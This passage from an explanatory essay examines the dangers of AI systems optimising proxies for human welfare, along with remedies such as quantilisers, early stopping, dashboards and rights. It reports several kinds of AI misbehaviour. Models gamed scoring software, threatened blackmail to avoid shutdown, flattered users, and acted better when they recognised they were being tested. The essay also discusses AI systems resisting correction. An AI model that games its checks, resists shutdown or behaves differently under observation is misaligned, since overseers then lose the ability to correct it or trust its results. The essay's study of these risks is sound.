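bits ≥ (1/p) × [t × log₂(t/v) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v))]

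We can think of the objective as a list of outcomes in order of preference. The agent goes down the list until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent will typically pass about a million entries first. The designer does not know in advance where the agent will stop, so enough of the outcomes on the list have to be good to make an unknown stopping point acceptable. The table assumes that one outcome in a thousand is good.

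| Chance that an outcome is attainable | Bits needed to average 0.4 | Bits needed to average 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 500 million |

A person who chooses between two options supplies at most one bit, so three billion bits would take at least three billion choices. Marklund and colleagues suggest that real cases would require far more information. They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome in full takes more information than picking out a good one. If one outcome in a million is good, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description would be.

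The conclusion depends heavily on how much the designer can leave the agent to work out. In the main theorem, learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single blade of grass. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent can generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that this would hardly help, assuming that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach. That assumption seems too pessimistic for human welfare, because "people are healthy and free" covers an immense number of outcomes. If a capable agent could reach at least one of them in half of all possible circumstances, the first row would apply, and the theorem would require only six bits.

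The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. But people's values developed in this world and largely concern things it can supply, such as food, friends and health. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that today's development methods produce, but they point out that developers usually stop training early and release a system that no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly maximise anything, and they leave open whether it would behave as if it did.

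They call the more encouraging half of their work "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer supplies, some objective and some limited degree of optimisation will improve on the starting point, provided that some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand are better than others. If two policies look the same but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, choosing blindly gives an average of 0.5. Following a hint that is right 60 per cent of the time raises the average to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The agent gains by using the hint to choose between harmless options, and risks harm only if it treats the hint as a reason to try something extreme.

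### Would people notice in time?

A fixed objective does lasting damage only if people fail to replace it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how that could happen without a sudden disaster in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but it can't learn that way how to help Bob work out whether Alice would make society better. As such systems take over more of the economy and government, whatever is easy to measure improves fastest.

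Reported crime falls, partly because automated police forces discourage complaints and hide their own failures. Reported satisfaction rises whether or not people's lives are going well. Investors own more and more on paper, but their advisers falsely convince them that they are influencing the world. For a while, people notice such problems and repair the measures. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for them, so they hand that job to AI systems as well and judge the repairs by another measure.

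Critics expect people to notice and correct the problem, as they usually have. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan the best possible diet, it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a sensible diet. YouTube at first recommended whatever people clicked on, and later took account of what viewers said about the videos. On this view, people try a new tool on everything, discover where it gives silly answers and stop using it for those tasks.

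Dantzig could read his diet plan before following it, but an AI system that acts on its own plans may do harm before anyone reads them. A report that everyone is satisfied also looks much less suspicious than a plan to drink a bath full of vinegar. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why people might not correct the problem even if some of them saw it. A company or country that gave up its AI systems would fall behind its rivals. People who profited from the systems would lobby against restrictions. The figures would look excellent, so it would be hard to prove that anything was wrong. Society might no longer have enough human doctors, lawyers and managers to take over. Finally, the AI systems might resist correction.

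Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand, where Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them, and trade at first made Māori richer. By 1848 the British had bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep control. The example shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a permanent loss of power, though it is not evidence that AI systems would use such power as the British did.

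The scenario becomes permanent mainly because the systems resist attempts to reverse it, and Christiano agrees. If reported satisfaction is 9.5 and an honest survey would lower it to 7, a system that maximises reported satisfaction over many years has a reason to prevent the survey. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them reversed. A system with a narrow, short task has less reason to resist. Clarke imagines an automated police service that minimises complaints received by the end of each day. It would gain nothing from a ten-year campaign to change public opinion, but it might give better protection to people who do not complain.

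In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggests that while there is still time to act, AI systems will mostly replace individual workers instead of whole institutions. They will probably communicate in ordinary language, so an organisation full of them might be about as easy to understand as one full of people. Shah doesn't consider this a strong argument, and still thinks dependence and resistance are the main reasons to expect people to get stuck.

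It is unclear how bad this world would be. Clarke lists several possibilities. People might slowly die out as other species have, or live without disease or freedom in addictive virtual worlds. They might also lead better lives than we do today while controlling only a small part of what humanity could have had. Clarke thinks Christiano had something like this last possibility in mind. Such a world would be better than ours for the people living in it, but far worse than it could have been. They would also have no way to protect those lives if something worse later scored higher on the systems' measures.

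Clarke also discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. Reported crime in New York fell by 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke thinks the pressure to improve the figures may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. However, people did discover the false reporting, and even 40 per cent is a large fall in crime.

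### Does understanding human values solve the problem?

Each of these arguments assumes that a system pursues a measure that leaves out or misjudges what people care about. Today's developers train chatbots on a huge range of human writing rather than telling them to maximise the HDI, and a chatbot can explain why locking people in their homes would be a bad way to improve their lives. So one might expect a more capable system to understand people even better and avoid crude mistakes.

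Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, developed this reply in a 2023 essay. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty of specifying values with a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her far away from the building, which then explodes and throws her body clear. For years, people took this to show that writing down an objective that captured everything we care about would be extremely hard. Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this part of the problem look much easier. It can tell that the explosion is not a rescue, and its judgements about ordinary outcomes are about as sensible as most people's, so designers could use those judgements to specify what they want. Barnett claimed only that this should change our view of how hard specification is, not that it made AI safe.

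Yudkowsky replied that the essay had misread the older argument. A very capable system was always going to understand what people value, because understanding people helps it predict them. The difficulty was making it act on those values. A skilled con artist knows that a victim wants to keep their savings, but this gives the con artist no reason to leave the money alone.

Barnett and Yudkowsky were partly addressing different questions. Barnett was asking whether designers can obtain a good description of human values, and Yudkowsky whether a system that contains such a description will act on it. Barnett's point still matters, because an adequate description gives designers something to aim at that they lacked before. But maximising remains dangerous, because an understanding of values that works well for answering questions may badly overrate one outcome, and that can be enough to mislead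 a maximiser, as in the example of the two trains.

In two sets of tests from 2025, AI models could describe the right behaviour but did something else, which supports Yudkowsky's distinction. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When the task was to write a faster program, for example, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out. METR asked the model ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it said no every time. Anthropic tested models by having them handle email for a fictional company, where they discovered that an executive was about to shut them down. Many of them threatened to reveal the executive's affair, and some had written in their reasoning that this would be unethical. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so the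 test does not show how often they would do such things in ordinary use.

The evidence from 2026 is more hopeful, since cheating on software tasks fell sharply from one Claude model to the next. The earlier model probably already knew that looking up the official solution was cheating. If so, the improvement came from changing what the model does with that knowledge, which Yudkowsky considers the hard part. But researchers could find the cheating in these tests by inspecting what the model did, so a system that had learned only to avoid detectable cheating would improve on them too. The difference between that and learning not to cheat would matter most once the system could do things that nobody could inspect.

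## How can welfare be measured and pursued more safely?

Even when people can't be sure what a powerful optimiser has learned, they can improve the measure it uses, limit how hard it searches, correct it as it runs, or rule out some actions regardless of how well they score. Several of these remedies depend on someone noticing harm that the measure misses.

### Dashboards

The simplest way to stop a government maximising a single measure of welfare is to report several measures separately. In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to pay less attention to production and more to people's wellbeing, measured in several ways. The commission compared a single combined measure to a dial that merges a car's speed with the fuel left in its tank, which would be no use to the driver.

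In the most recent international proposal, *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP sets out a dashboard of 31 indicators covering peace, human rights and the planet, current wellbeing, fairness between people, and the resources left for the future. Nearly half come from the UN's existing development goals, which means many countries already collect them. Governments have often ignored others, such as loneliness and trust in strangers.

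This dashboard would expose the confinement regime only slightly better than the HDI would. Healthy life expectancy and reading scores would rise, and murders would probably fall. The share of rural people living within two kilometres of an all-season road would stay the same, although nobody could use the road. But reported loneliness would probably jump and life satisfaction would drop, provided people felt safe answering honestly. None of the 31 indicators measures whether people can leave home, vote or criticise the government.

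A dashboard also can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall, as the experts acknowledge. A minister can therefore cite only the indicators that improved. Anyone choosing between two programmes must still weigh the indicators against each other, and an AI system told to improve the dashboard would need a rule for doing so, which would be a composite index even if nobody published it.

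The experts considered publishing such an index but could not agree on one. One candidate starts with household income and reduces it if inequality is high, then reduces it again if health or the environment falls short of a benchmark. A country that has reached the health benchmark does not raise its score by increasing life expectancy further. But the index does not cap income, so a government that maximised it would end up pursuing ever higher income. The United Nations (2026) reports that governments are also divided, with some wanting no headline number, some a few and others a single index. Talks towards a General Assembly resolution resumed in November 2026.

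### Why the HDI changed its mean

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three scores, so a gain in income could offset an equal loss in education, however little education people had. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* gives this as the reason UNDP switched to the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the scores' product. The table compares the two means for an invented country.

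| Health, education, income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 (more education) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1.0, 0.3, 0.9 (more health) | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.9, 0, 0.9 (no education) | 0.60 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whichever score goes up by 0.1. The geometric mean rises nearly three times as much if that increase is in education rather than health, because the education score is much lower. Someone maximising the new index therefore has a reason to improve a country's weakest dimension, and cannot abandon any dimension altogether.

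The change also altered how the index trades one good against another, which few users would have noticed. Ravallion showed in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the change greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. We can see this by using the index's current minimums and maximums to calculate how much extra income per head would keep the HDI unchanged if everyone lived a year less.

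| Country | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy 50, income $500 | $54 | $29 |
| Life expectancy 80, income $40,000 | $4,290 | $4,280 |

A government, or any other optimiser, that maximised the score from the new formula would let people in the poor country die a year earlier in exchange for $29 a year. UNDP does not recommend this exchange.

The change also set off an argument about Africa. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post for New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), a defender of the new formula argued that people should judge it by its principles, not by which countries look worse under it. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a critic agreed that the old formula was dubious but objected that switching to the new one sharply lowered the scores of many sub-Saharan countries even with the same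 data. The defender's principle is fair, but a surprising result can also reveal a principle that nobody meant to adopt, as the $29 does.

Multiplying the scores does not protect a good that the index leaves out, so the confinement regime could still raise its HDI. If UNDP added freedom as a fourth score, and confinement cut it from 0.7 to 0.05, the index would fall from 0.75 to 0.41. This large drop would reveal the harm, but only because someone had thought to include freedom and found an honest way to measure it.

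### Stopping early and settling for enough

Another approach is to accept a flawed measure and optimise it less. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, true reward rose and then fell in about a fifth of cases. They also derived a rule for when to stop optimising. They express the difference between the proxy and the true objective as an angle. At 0 degrees the two rank every policy in the same order, and the larger the angle, the more they disagree. The designer has to supply θ, the largest angle that seems possible.

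As optimisation goes on, each further change in behaviour tends to raise the proxy by less. The rule is to stop when

gain in proxy per unit of change < sin θ × steepest possible gain

Past this point, at least one objective within θ of the proxy would begin to fall, and it might be the true one.

In the health and freedom example, the proxy is health and true value is health plus freedom. The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the rule sets the limit at sin 45°, or about 0.71. Starting from (3, 3), the optimiser first uses the spare budget and gains one unit of health per unit of change. When it has to start cutting freedom, the gain drops to about 0.55, which is below the limit, so the rule stops it at (3.58, 3). True value there is 6.58, the highest on that route. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would set the limit at 0.34, and the optimiser would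 continue until freedom fell to about 2.4 and true value to about 6.3.

In the simulations, where Karwowski and colleagues knew the angle, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as results might get worse under any possible objective, even if they would have kept improving under most. That loss is worth accepting where a fall would be disastrous, but not where it would only be a nuisance. Estimating the angle for human welfare would be much harder than in a grid world, though they suggest that experts could help by judging outcomes directly.

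The economist Herbert Simon described a simpler form of restraint, *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. A government might accept any policy that brings its HDI to 0.80. Once it has found one, it has no reason to look for anything more extreme. However, it is still judging policies by the proxy, so it would also accept house arrest, which scores 0.83. The result depends heavily on which policies the government considers first. If it starts with clinics and schools, it will probably stop there. If it sets the threshold so high that only confinement meets it, satisficing gives the same result as maximising.

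### Choosing at random from the better ordinary options

The abstract in *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a *quantiliser*, which limits the search to things people already do.

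1. List the options that people ordinarily choose, and how often they choose each.
2. Rank the options by the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction, q.
4. Pick one of those at random, favouring each in proportion to how often people choose it.

Suppose q is 0.1 and there are 1,000 equally common plans. The quantiliser keeps the best 100 and picks one of them. The chance of any given plan therefore either falls to zero or rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so if we count only harms,

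expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

Suppose one of the plans does 5,000 units of harm and the others do none. A person choosing in the ordinary way does an expected 5 units of harm. If the proxy ranks the harmful plan first, a maximiser does 5,000 units for certain, while the quantiliser does an expected 50. The bound holds however bad the proxy is, because the worst possible ranking puts all the harmful plans in the top tenth.

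Lowering q gives better scores but weaker protection. At q = 0.001 the quantiliser keeps only one plan, so it acts as a maximiser over the list. At any setting, it will never produce a treatment that nobody would have thought of trying, which is a drawback if people wanted a powerful system to find one.

Ten times ordinary harm may also be far too much. If ordinary prescribing errors kill 50 patients a year, the bound allows up to 500 deaths. When a system quantilises a series of choices one at a time, the factor multiplies with each choice. A disaster that needs three bad choices could become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. A designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but then needs examples of whole plans to rank.

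*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the proxy overlooks benefits as well as harms. A few ordinary plans might do enormous unmeasured good and a few others enormous unmeasured harm, so that ordinary behaviour looks harmless on balance. A quantiliser could then discard all the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones, with arbitrarily bad results. Carey proves that if the omitted effects have no limit in either direction, only copying ordinary behaviour offers any guarantee.

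Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, moving a hopping robot and playing pinball. Systems that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three, for instance by trapping the pinball between two bumpers, and quantilisers got better true scores than they did. But quantilisers clearly beat imitation of human players only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball. Researchers are still unsure how to build quantilisers at scale. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantiliser an open problem.

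### Correcting the measure as the world changes

People would give up less through restraint if they could repair the proxy before it did harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the optimiser to change anything the proxy leaves out. If freedom has to stay at 3, any gain in health is a gain in true value, and the optimiser stops when it runs out of spare budget. They also suggest letting people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This works in their model as long as the optimiser never wastes resources, changes the world faster than people can react, or interferes with people replacing the proxy.

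Combining the two ideas provably lets people reach the best possible state. In each round, the optimiser may trade between the feature where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, but must leave all other features unchanged. For example, true value might be health plus freedom plus learning, with a budget of 2^health + 2^freedom + 2^learning ≤ 26.

| | Health | Freedom | Learning | True value |
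|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.000 |
| Trade health against learning | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 9.340 |
| Trade freedom against health | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 9.345 |
| Best possible | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 9.346 |

Two rounds achieve nearly everything that is achievable, although no single proxy ever included all three features.

Neth objects that this requires measurements people lacked, which is why they used a proxy. To run the first round, someone has to know that health is scarce, learning is plentiful and freedom has not changed. Anyone who knew that could have included freedom in the measure from the start. The objection is decisive if a feature can never be measured, but weaker if measuring it is merely expensive, since a ministry could afford a thorough survey every five years but not every week.

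Neth's own suggestion, *chill optimisation*, is less demanding. People pick the best proxy they can, pursue it, and stop if things seem to be getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, not by how much or why. They are not guaranteed to end up better off than they began, since things might get worse at once, but they will not keep pursuing the same proxy as things get worse.

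Stopping in time then depends on noticing the decline. According to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, several of the indicators on its dashboard currently arrive with an average delay of two to four years. If a policy lowers true value by 3 points a year, people will have lost 6 to 12 points before the decline appears in those figures. Neth adds that a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster, and that officials may have legal or institutional reasons to continue the policy. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

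Schools and hospitals offer some practical examples. Chicago caught cheating teachers by retesting their classes under supervision, and researchers judged No Child Left Behind by a test that carried no rewards. Comparing England with Scotland helped separate the effect of hospital targets from other changes. Each check worked because it used information that nobody had been rewarded for improving. If a government later attached bonuses to the independent test, it would need a new independent test.

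### Rights, floors, voice and exit

Some protections do not need a measure of welfare. The UN experts write that torture and forced disappearances "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and they want institutional safeguards alongside the dashboard.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a right raises the lower bound on whatever it protects. With no protection for freedom, an optimiser that maximises health ends with health at 4.25 and freedom at 0, an outcome worth 4.25. If the law forbids it to cut freedom below 2, health ends at 4 and freedom at 2, worth 6. A floor of 3 gives health of 3.58 and freedom of 3, worth 6.58. People get exactly as much freedom as the law guarantees, so lawmakers who expect a powerful optimiser need to set floors at a level people could happily live with, rather than only ruling out the worst abuses.

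Officials can falsify a statistic to meet a floor, just as they can to meet any other target. A right that individuals can enforce is harder to evade, because the person harmed brings the complaint. A prisoner can ask a court for release without showing that the national index fell. This protection fails if the government controls the courts, or if nobody thought to prohibit the harm. Rigid rights also have drawbacks. In 2020 many governments confined people to their homes to slow the spread of COVID-19, and an absolute ban on confinement would have prevented this however many lives were at stake. Human rights law allows such restrictions when they are necessary, proportionate and temporary, which would permit a lockdown but not the confinement regime.

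The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between complaining about a failing institution, which he called voice, and leaving it, which he called exit. China's Great Leap Forward shows what can happen when people have neither. From 1958, local officials under pressure to report record harvests greatly exaggerated their figures, and the state took grain based on those reports. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. Sen has argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because journalists report hunger early and governments have to face the voters. But voice is better at stopping sudden disasters than slow ones. Sen also observed that democratic India had tolerated widespread malnutrition, which makes less dramatic news. Nor can people rely on voice if they are outvoted, have already been expelled or are not yet born.

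Exit, or people choosing to leave, is informative about welfare because it is hard to fake. About three million people left East Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the government could not have explained that away with production figures. The weakness of exit as a measure is that a government can stop people from leaving, as East Germany did with the wall. Old, sick and poor people often cannot leave even when the border is open, and nobody could leave a world run by a single AI system.

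Requiring consent is stricter still. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however many years of life the operation would add. This requirement would have protected the Cuban women whose doctors pressed them into abortions. It cannot govern every policy, because if everyone affected had to consent, a single factory owner could veto a law against air pollution. It also gives little protection against a system that can change what people want, as the chatbots trained on clicks learned to do with their most persuadable users.

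### Explaining principles to AI systems

Developers have also begun to explain to AI systems why they should behave in certain ways, hoping this will guide them in situations that measures and rules do not cover. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It mostly gives reasons, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. Anthropic worries that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this does not help them, may learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

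Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes people's approval from their welfare. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing and avoid flattery. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because the conversation was good for them and not because they feel compelled to.

Some absolute prohibitions remain, including one on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic frames them as limits on what Claude does, not as goals for it to promote, so Claude must never help to build a biological weapon but does not have to minimise the number of such weapons in the world. They are duties like the judge's duty not to convict an innocent man. A system can obey them all at once by declining to act, so none of them can give it a reason to empty the cities. When Claude's other aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants it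 to give priority to not undermining human oversight, because training may have given it mistaken values that people need to correct.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public account of how its models should behave. The document now centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means that models should serve what people value and treat instructions as normally the best evidence of that. OpenAI keeps firm boundaries and human oversight but has dropped much of its detailed advice on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement for cases no instruction covers.

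Principles of this kind can protect things that no index includes. A model that understands why house arrest is a bad way to lengthen lives can apply the same reasoning to a policy nobody has imagined. But developers still have to train the model to act on the principles, which they do by scoring its behaviour, often with another AI system. That score is a proxy for following the principles, and a model could learn to score well without following them.

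This has already happened in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, even though its Model Spec included a principle against doing so. The company had changed the training signals without changing the written principle, and the model's behaviour followed the signals.

Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, got more encouraging results by training two models to read and reason about written principles against acting covertly. In tests designed to tempt the models, covert behaviour such as secretly breaking rules fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. However, the trained models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this recognition made them behave better. The improvement in ordinary use was therefore probably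 smaller. Both models are now old, and the results do not separate the effect of explaining the principles from that of training on them.

AI models developed under the same general approach can behave very differently. Anthropic released both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 after publishing its constitution, yet Fable 5 cheated far more often on the same software benchmark. Having a constitution therefore cannot explain the difference.
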